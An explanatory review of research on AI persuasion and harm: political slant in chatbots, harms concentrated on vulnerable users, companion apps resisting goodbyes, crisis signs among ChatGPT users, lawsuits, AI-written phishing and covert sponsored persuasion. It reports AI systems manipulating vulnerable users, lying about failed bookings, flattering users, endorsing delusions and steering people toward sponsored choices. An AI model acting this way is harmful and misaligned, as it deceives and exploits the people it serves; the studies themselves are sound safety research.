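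A company can reach the people who already use its assistant without paying for advertising. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users as early as March 2025. If one of these chatbots favours one side of a question, everyone who asks it about that question gets a slanted answer, and the company needs no data about the users.

Some slants are obvious, as when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. Velez and colleagues introduce their experiment with this episode. A steady preference for some arguments or sources would be harder to notice, and it can arise without anyone planning it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found significant differences between models in how they frame answers to everyday political questions.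 A model may also lean differently on a particular subject, such as climate change, than it does overall, so its users may move in different directions on different issues.

A writing assistant can spread a slant without presenting an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' own opinions in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions limited which ideas they considered.

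Chatbots with a political slant can have a similar effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which biased models shifted people's policy opinions and their division of a public budget towards the model's side, even when that side was not their own party's. Recognising the bias gave people little protection. A warning beforehand may work better, because people who notice a slant midway may already have accepted some of the arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that some participants were told that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The chatbot was then less able to correct their misconceptions about economics, so the warning also made them more resistant to accurate information.

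Search results can have this effect without any conversation. In one experiment from *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, people searched for information on whether sexual orientation is inborn or a choice, and the results favoured one answer. The number of people who chose that answer rose from 135 to 159. The paper reports this as a 17.8% increase, which is relative to the initial 135 and not a rise of 17.8 percentage points among everyone who saw biased results.

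People also adopt an AI's errors in non-political tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who did a simulated medical diagnosis task with an AI kept making its mistakes when they later did the task alone. This suggests how a shared error could spread through health advice, but because the diagnosis was invented, the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

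All these experiments made sure that people encountered the slant. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment to test what happens when people encounter it only if it comes up in ordinary use. They also analysed one of their questions on a universal basic income as if it were a ballot proposal. The slant moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Among 10 million voters, 1 point is 100,000 votes, and the interval runs from 160,000 votes against the intended direction to 370,000 in favour of it. The result is therefore consistent with both a harmless slant and one that would decide a close election.

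The estimate allows for the 40% of users who never encountered the subject, but ordinary users would probably encounter it less often. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. The effect also seems to have faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. On the other hand, the chatbot was instructed to be restrained, and the researchers had not trained it to persuade, which a determined company might do.

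### Why so little is visible outside experiments

If AI is so persuasive, its effects should be easier to find. Simon argues that they are hard to find because it is difficult to get people's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold. Tadepalli makes a similar argument, citing evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections and covert influence campaigns.

The evidence on attention is strong. Of the 1.7% of voters who replied to the texting chatbot, only 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more. A campaign that texted a million people would therefore get between 1,700 and 3,400 long conversations. People rarely bring up elections with their own assistants either. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with its Claude models concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.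 But a small share can still be a large number. If people had 100 million conversations a day, 0.01% would be 10,000 requests for voting advice, all from people who were already paying attention.

Simon's point about settled views fits the experiments less well. The openly persuasive conversation about a basic income went against each person's existing position and still had a large effect. But Velez and colleagues chose that subject because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. People may also have less settled views on an unfamiliar medical treatment than on abortion, so experience with political persuasion may be a poor guide to persuasion about health.

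Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of that and did badly. But an AI-generated ad can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can, and the result doesn't show how Republicans would have done without the ads. Tadepalli adds that successful AI persuasion should have produced a late swing that the polls partly missed, whereas the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, the last polls would already reflect any earlier persuasion, and a four-point error could easily hide a later effect of half a point.

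The record of covert influence campaigns has a similar weakness. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. But OpenAI had caught all five, and a successful campaign might be harder to catch.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include deception and building relationships, and places AI's skill at it somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. But if the main obstacle is reach, low impact is poor evidence of low skill. Linch also describes a case of AI persuading people outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their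 opinions. The accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98% of real users, though the members had come looking for an argument, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.

### What researchers could detect

Small effects on many people are hard to detect. A trial would need about 90,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10.0% to 10.4%. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against large swings, but only weak evidence against an effect of this size.

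One solution is to combine many trials. Athey and colleagues pooled more than 800 experiments by 174 organisations, each too small to detect small effects reliably. Another solution is to randomise whole areas and use official records, as Breza and colleagues did with about 7,000 postal areas. The 3.5% fall in infections they detected is close in size to the 4% relative rise in the example. The developer of an assistant could give different versions to randomly chosen areas and compare vaccination rates or election results. Outside researchers could do this only with the developer's help.

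Auditors could detect a slant without measuring its effect, because the slant has to appear in what the assistant writes. Velez and colleagues suggest checking whether a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same questions. Their own chatbot mentioned a basic income in 3.4% of conversations, so a sample of 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of including at least one mention. Recognising the slant would be harder, because the chatbot took the side that its user opposed. An auditor who pooled all its answers would find arguments on both sides. Auditors would need test accounts with different opinions and histories to detect a slant that depends on the user.

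## Harms concentrated in a few people

A rise in vaccine refusal from 10.0% to 10.4% treats every parent as slightly more likely to refuse. But an average gain can also come from a large effect on very few people. If tailoring moves everyone by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, the average effect is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if tailoring moves one person in a hundred by 40 points and does nothing to the other 99:

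average effect = share of people affected × effect on each of them

Which of these happened may not matter much for a question like fuel tax. If the scale measured hopelessness, the second pattern would be an emergency for one person in every hundred, while the first would be trivial.

A group can improve on average even when someone in it is harmed. If 99 people each improve by 0.8 points and one gets worse by 39, the average is still an improvement of about 0.4 points.

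Looking at how widely the scores vary does not help much either. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 25 without tailoring. If one person in a hundred moves by 40 points, whatever their starting score, the standard deviation becomes

√(25² + 0.01 × 0.99 × 40²) ≈ 25.3

Researchers would need roughly 50,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably. They can't look for the people who moved 40 points, because they see each person only with tailoring or only without it.

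### Why tailoring trials would have missed them

Most tailoring trials were far too small to detect rare effects. If each of the four groups in Bull and colleagues' exercise trial had 68 people, a group had about an even chance of containing nobody from the most sensitive 1% of the population. A trial with no cases of a problem among n people can rule out only rates above about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a problem that affects 7 people in 10,000 would require about 4,300 people in the tailored group, with no cases among them.

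Noar and colleagues' review of printed materials covered enough people to look for harms that affect only a few, but it measured health behaviours and pooled the results into an average. A count of mammograms would not show that a letter had left one reader badly distressed.

People in crisis are also unlikely to volunteer for a study of exercise or diet, and researchers have good reasons not to enrol them. The 168 people in Aguilera and colleagues' walking study did have symptoms of depression, but the main result was still an average step count. Finally, sending people a few booklets and checking on them some months later cannot show what happens when someone spends hours a day in conversation with a chatbot. The older trials therefore offer little evidence for or against rare, severe harm from chatbots.

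### How training can single out vulnerable users

A system can treat vulnerable people differently even if nobody has told it to. The contextual bandits in walking apps learned to send whatever got people to walk. If the reward is the user's approval, the same kind of learning favours whatever each user likes to hear. Most people may prefer honest advice about their drinking, while a few prefer encouragement to carry on. When s is the share of these few, the average approval is

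(1 − s) × approval from most users + s × approval from the few

A model that can't tell the two groups apart has to give everyone the same reply, and the majority's preference determines which one. If it can tell them apart, it can maximise approval in each group separately. The minority's share of users, s, then affects how much the model gains by treating them differently, but not which reply they approve of. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the rest only of honesty. Honest replies to everyone get 98% approval, and learning to encourage the 2% raises that to 100%.

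Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and put it through repeated rounds of training:

1. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models.
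2. The simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

The conversations covered therapy-style talks, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. For example, it encouraged harmful habits and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

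In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then made only some of the users vulnerable, using background notes that described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result held when the notes did not explicitly call the vulnerable users gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

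Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

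Standard tests did not reveal the problem. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored the same as before on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them). Adding the safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. Like the average in a tailoring trial, these tests can miss harm to a small group, because they rarely include the kind of user the model misbehaves with.

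The experiment shows that approval training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in commercial products. The researchers simulated the users and gave them clear weaknesses to exploit. The models were also small by today's standards, though larger ones from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

A commercial case followed a few months later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become far too agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training that had kept sycophancy in check. Its tests before release had looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The problem was easy to notice because the model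 flattered almost everybody, and the update might have stayed in service much longer if it had affected only 2% of users.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying it was leaving.

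| App | Goodbyes met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can operate without them.

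The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, but curiosity and anger did for some tactics. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

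An extra minute or so does little harm by itself, and in another experiment the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app. But the heaviest users may encounter them most. Across Flourish and two chatbots not in the table, 12% to 23% of real conversations contained a goodbye, depending on the chatbot. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was more than half. The study did not follow anyone long enough to show whether repeated exposure to the tactics leads to dependence.

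The messages in the experiment didn't depend on personal data, since everyone in a group saw the same words. Harm can therefore fall mainly on a few people for two reasons. A model may treat them differently, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, or it may treat everyone alike while some people are much more susceptible. The second kind of harm doesn't depend on how much tailoring increases a message's effect.

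### Loneliness and dependence over weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the largest randomised study of chatbots and loneliness, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

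People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But the researchers randomised only the kind of conversation, so something else could explain the link with time spent. For example, a break-up in the second week might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to the chatbot more.

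The comparisons between randomised groups don't suggest that human-like design is simply dangerous. At the same level of daily use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although these advantages faded with heavier use. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who conversed freely. Randomisation doesn't fully protect these comparisons from bias, because the voices led people to talk for longer and the analysis then adjusted for time spent.

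Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

The study also had few heavy users. People spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes, so the study didn't cover people who spend several hours a day with one. After the first week, average emotional dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, but this average would hardly have changed if a few people had become seriously dependent.

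Two experiments did compare a companion with no companion, and neither found harm on average:

- In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked with a companion each day were significantly less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week.
- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

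These results count against the idea that companions make the typical user lonelier within a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about the worst-affected users. The loneliness experiment analysed only people who completed all seven days, which excluded anyone who stopped because the conversations upset them. In the Replika trial, a group of about 90 people would have had a 40% chance of including nobody from the most susceptible 1%.

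Longer-term evidence is less favourable, but it isn't randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for differences between those who returned and those who didn't, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left. The survey also can't rule out that people whose friendships were already failing turned to a companion and kept using it.

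### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

Trials with a few hundred people cannot show how common severe problems are, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can at least look for warning signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show such signs in a given week:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number per 100 million users |
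|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would flag about 560 people correctly and 500 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

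These figures show how many people in a vulnerable state use ChatGPT, but not whether it harmed any of them. Some would have been psychotic or suicidal in any given week without a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. If it made matters worse for 1% of the 150,000 people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1,500 people in a week.

OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5, which it said had cut undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the updated model behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier version. Clinicians rating the replies agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of judgement. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations,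 where the most dependent users are likely to be.

The problem had not disappeared by August 2026. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which a chatbot and its user build up a false belief together. It gave current models the earlier part of these conversations to continue, and they still showed behaviour typical of such spirals. The test is demanding because the conversation has already gone wrong when the model takes over. It also measures only what models write, not how their writing affects the people who read it.

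### What the cases and lawsuits show

Chat logs give the most detailed picture of how a delusional spiral develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is a study of the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Such logs can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, which is a failure whether or not the endorsement changed the outcome. Because the researchers recruited people who already reported harm, the logs can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

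Medical records provide a less selective sample. Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and reported 38 for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, most often by worsening delusions (Aarhus University, *New research*). The true number could be higher, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient discussed a delusion with ChatGPT doesn't establish that ChatGPT made the delusion worse.

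Most of the court cases involve OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, are suing the company for wrongful death and defective design. Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, concern six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

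In another case, the person killed was not the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid beliefs about his mother (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

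A California court brought together the first twelve state cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict product liability, or a service, as the company argues. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of illegal practices, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

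One of the 33 suits alleges something close to harmful tailoring. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about a Stoic philosopher, and kept that role after he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). If the account is right, the chatbot could adapt to what Mathias had told it without needing a stored profile.

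These are allegations, and lawyers choose which parts of a long conversation to put in a complaint. A verdict would help establish what happened to one person, but not how many other users are at risk or how many a chatbot has helped.

### Cause, coincidence and self-selection

With so many users, some tragedies will involve a chatbot by coincidence. If 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate, there would be 10,000 such deaths a year among 100 million chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to a chatbot about their distress. If chatbots raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 100 more or 100 fewer deaths a year, but the prevented deaths would not appear in case reports or lawsuits. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots can sometimes help to prevent suicide.

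Distress can also be a cause of chatbot use rather than a result of it. Someone who is becoming paranoid may stop trusting friends and doctors and talk to a chatbot for hours. The chat log would then grow along with the delusion, even if the chatbot did nothing to strengthen the delusion. Early symptoms could also lead to heavy use that then makes the same person's symptoms worse.

Other causes are often present. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to substance use. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it may have prolonged an episode that it did not start. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the reported cases can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce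 delusions but "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". In October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, still described the evidence as mostly case reports, opinion pieces and simulations.

It is plausible that chatbots sometimes cause severe harm, though how often and in whom is uncertain. Conversations with AI can change people's beliefs, training a model for approval can teach it to encourage harmful behaviour, and the logs contain examples of chatbots endorsing delusions. But no study has yet traced these steps from a model's training to a measured rise in psychosis or suicide.

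A randomised rollout could supply the missing comparison. A developer with a new version that it expects to be safer for people in distress could give it to a random half of consenting users a few months before the rest. Nobody would receive a model that the developer had deliberately made worse. Researchers would then compare hospital admissions and other serious events in the two halves, using medical records so that people who stopped using the chatbot would still count. If the older version had been making crises worse, the half with the new version should have fewer serious events, but if distressed people were only drawn to chatbots, both halves should have about the same number.

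A study comparing how often people have a serious crisis with two versions of a chatbot would have to be very large. If 10 in 10,000 people had a crisis with the safer version and 15 in 10,000 with the older one, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each half of the study for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the older version's rate was only 11 in 10,000, they would need about 1.6 million in each half. Few university teams could recruit that many people, but the largest chatbot companies could.

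The rollout would compare two versions of a chatbot, so it would not show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none. To test that, researchers could offer a random selection of heavy users help to cut down, and report how many people in each group got much worse or much better as well as the averages. They could also randomise whether the safer version remembers earlier conversations, to test whether personalisation contributes to the harm. If crises were equally common with and without memory, stored personal data would be an unlikely cause, though the model could still adapt to what people say within a conversation.

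## Harms from using personal data to choose, deceive or exploit

In a tailoring trial, the researchers choose the participants, and the messages are open about who is writing and why. Lenders, fraudsters and advertisers are not bound by these conditions and can use personal data in ways the trials do not test. A small gain from tailored wording is therefore poor evidence that these other uses are harmless.

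### Finding people who are ready to act

Suppose one adult in a hundred is short enough of money to consider a very expensive loan. An ad leads 5% of these people to take a loan they would not otherwise have taken, and has no effect on anyone else. If the lender shows the ad to 10,000 randomly chosen adults, about 100 of them are short of money, and 5 take the loan. If personal data allow the lender to pick 10,000 people of whom half are short of money, the same ad produces 250 extra loans.

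extra loans = people reached × share who are ready to act × effect of the ad on those people

Tailoring the wording changes only the last term. If it made the ad a third more effective, a generous assumption, the random audience would produce about 7 loans instead of 5. Personal data can change the middle term most, but researchers running a trial deliberately keep that term the same in every group, because otherwise they couldn't isolate the effect of the wording.

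Selection can also seem more effective than it is, because many people who are short of money would have borrowed from someone anyway. A lender that counts every loan after an ad will therefore credit the ad with too many. The example includes only the loans the ad caused, a number that real advertisers seldom know.

Timing works in much the same way. A gambler who ignores an offer on most days may accept it on payday. A conversation can reveal such a moment better than a profile can, because people often mention what they are about to decide. OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT partly on this basis, offering businesses the chance to reach people "as they explore, compare and decide what to buy" (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, October 2026). By then, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. According to Osmundson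 (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model interprets the user's intent over several turns of conversation, and the system auctions the ad space.

OpenAI's rules exclude some of the worst uses. According to its *Ads in ChatGPT* page, the system shows no ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and none to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Past chats and memory can affect which ads users see, but users can switch this off, and advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. However, the page does not list debt as a sensitive topic, and financial firms can advertise if they meet certain criteria. A lender might therefore be able to reach someone who has just described their money troubles, depending on how OpenAI applies those criteria.

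### A personal detail as false proof

In phishing, a scammer sends an email to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Personal details in the email serve as false proof of the sender's identity, rather than making the content more relevant as they do in an honest message. Someone who reads about their current project and a colleague by name may conclude that the sender works with them, so the email doesn't have to change their opinion of anything.

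Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a large field test as part of a university's security training. They sent 7,741 staff one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
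| Personalised by people | 24.2% |

The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%. The rise to 10.0%, converted from an odds ratio, is an effect size (d) of about 0.56, nearly four times the average in the health trials.

Part of that difference comes from who received which email. The researchers grouped people by how much public information they could find about them, but most people who got a generic email fell outside these groups, and they clicked least. Among people with little public information, 12.7% clicked on the personalised AI email and 7.6% on the generic AI one (d of about 0.3). Among those with the most, the rates were 6.3% and 5.6% (d = 0.07). The generic figures come from few people, but they suggest the gain is closer to that of a tailored health message than the headline rates imply.

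More personal information did not make the AI's emails more effective, and Hackenburg and Margetts found the same with political messages. People with extensive public profiles may be warier, or the models may have used the extra facts badly. The success of the hand-written emails suggests that better use of the facts could achieve much more, although only 99 people received one. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, adds that the models were simple and the staff had already had security training, so other targets might click more often.

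A smaller experiment found the same click rate for phishing emails written by AI and by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% when a person helped the AI. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and human experts could easily differ by 20 points.

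In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails that contained varying amounts of personal detail and that they knew to be fake. When an email used only the name of the workplace, people said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. Adding their name and job title raised this to 36.4%, and adding their duties made no further difference. Also mentioning a colleague and a shared project raised it to 43.0%. With more personal detail, people who would not have clicked were also less likely to say they would report the email, which matters because a report can protect others.

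Wrong personal details gave the fraud away. One participant distrusted an email about lesson plans because they had never written any. Such mistakes hurt a fraudster much as falsely personalised appeals hurt the charities in Caffier and colleagues' first study. Consistent with this, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that, across 35 AI-written emails, readers were less suspicious of those they considered more personal (a correlation of −0.49).

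The evidence on older people concerns their exposure to fraud more than how much personal data makes fraud more effective. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The study did not compare these emails with generic or human-written ones. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Clicking also does not necessarily lead to losing money.

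Some fraudsters build trust over weeks instead of impersonating a colleague. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was actually an AI. At the end of the week, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. The sample is tiny, and the result concerns the AI's skill at building trust, not the value of personal data.

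In fraud, an average click rate also understates the risk to an organisation, because one click may be enough to let an attacker in. If ten staff act independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 33% with the generic email (3.9% each) and 65% with the personalised one (10.0% each). Among a hundred staff, the generic email alone gives a 98% chance, so personalisation adds the most risk when the organisation is small or the attacker is targeting one particular person.

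### Assistants that serve someone else

An assistant can mislead people about whose interests it serves without lying about its identity, as a fraudster does. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish persuasion, which guides people openly by argument, from manipulation, which pursues a hidden aim, often by exploiting biases or emotional weaknesses.

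The study's 233 participants considered imaginary decisions about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They talked with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with both a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics. In the personal conflicts, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the hidden aim alone, 41.5% with the tactics as well, and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. In the decisions about money, both manipulative assistants produced harmful shifts about 60% of the time. The paper gives the neutral figure for these decisions as 35.8% in one place and 28.3% in another, but the gap is large either way.

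Giving the assistant a list of tactics made little difference, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to make an assistant manipulative. Most participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful. But the choices were hypothetical, and people may take more care when they stand to lose their own money.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a situation closer to a real purchase. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five leading models.

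| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

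(Accuracy is the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were. People who noticed nothing scored zero.)

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it was instructed to persuade. That instruction added 34 points, and the labels did not reliably reduce the effect. The models used what people had told them, linking sponsored books to people's tastes far more often than they did other books. But the strongest predictors of success were warnings about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. The researchers did not randomise these tactics, so the link with success may not be causal.

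It is less clear that the readers lost anything. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. When they learned of the promotion, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points. Because the sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue, they were no worse than the others on average. A sponsor with an inferior or overpriced product would do more damage. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which most of 23 models, after mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. In the paper's own experiments, a short request from the user cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models, but this protects only users who think to make the request.

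Users seem to dislike the idea of advertising in answers. In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called it unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable. Meguellati and colleagues cite a study in which people often missed personalised ads inside a chatbot's replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them. A company therefore has a commercial reason to avoid hidden ads only if it expects users to find out.

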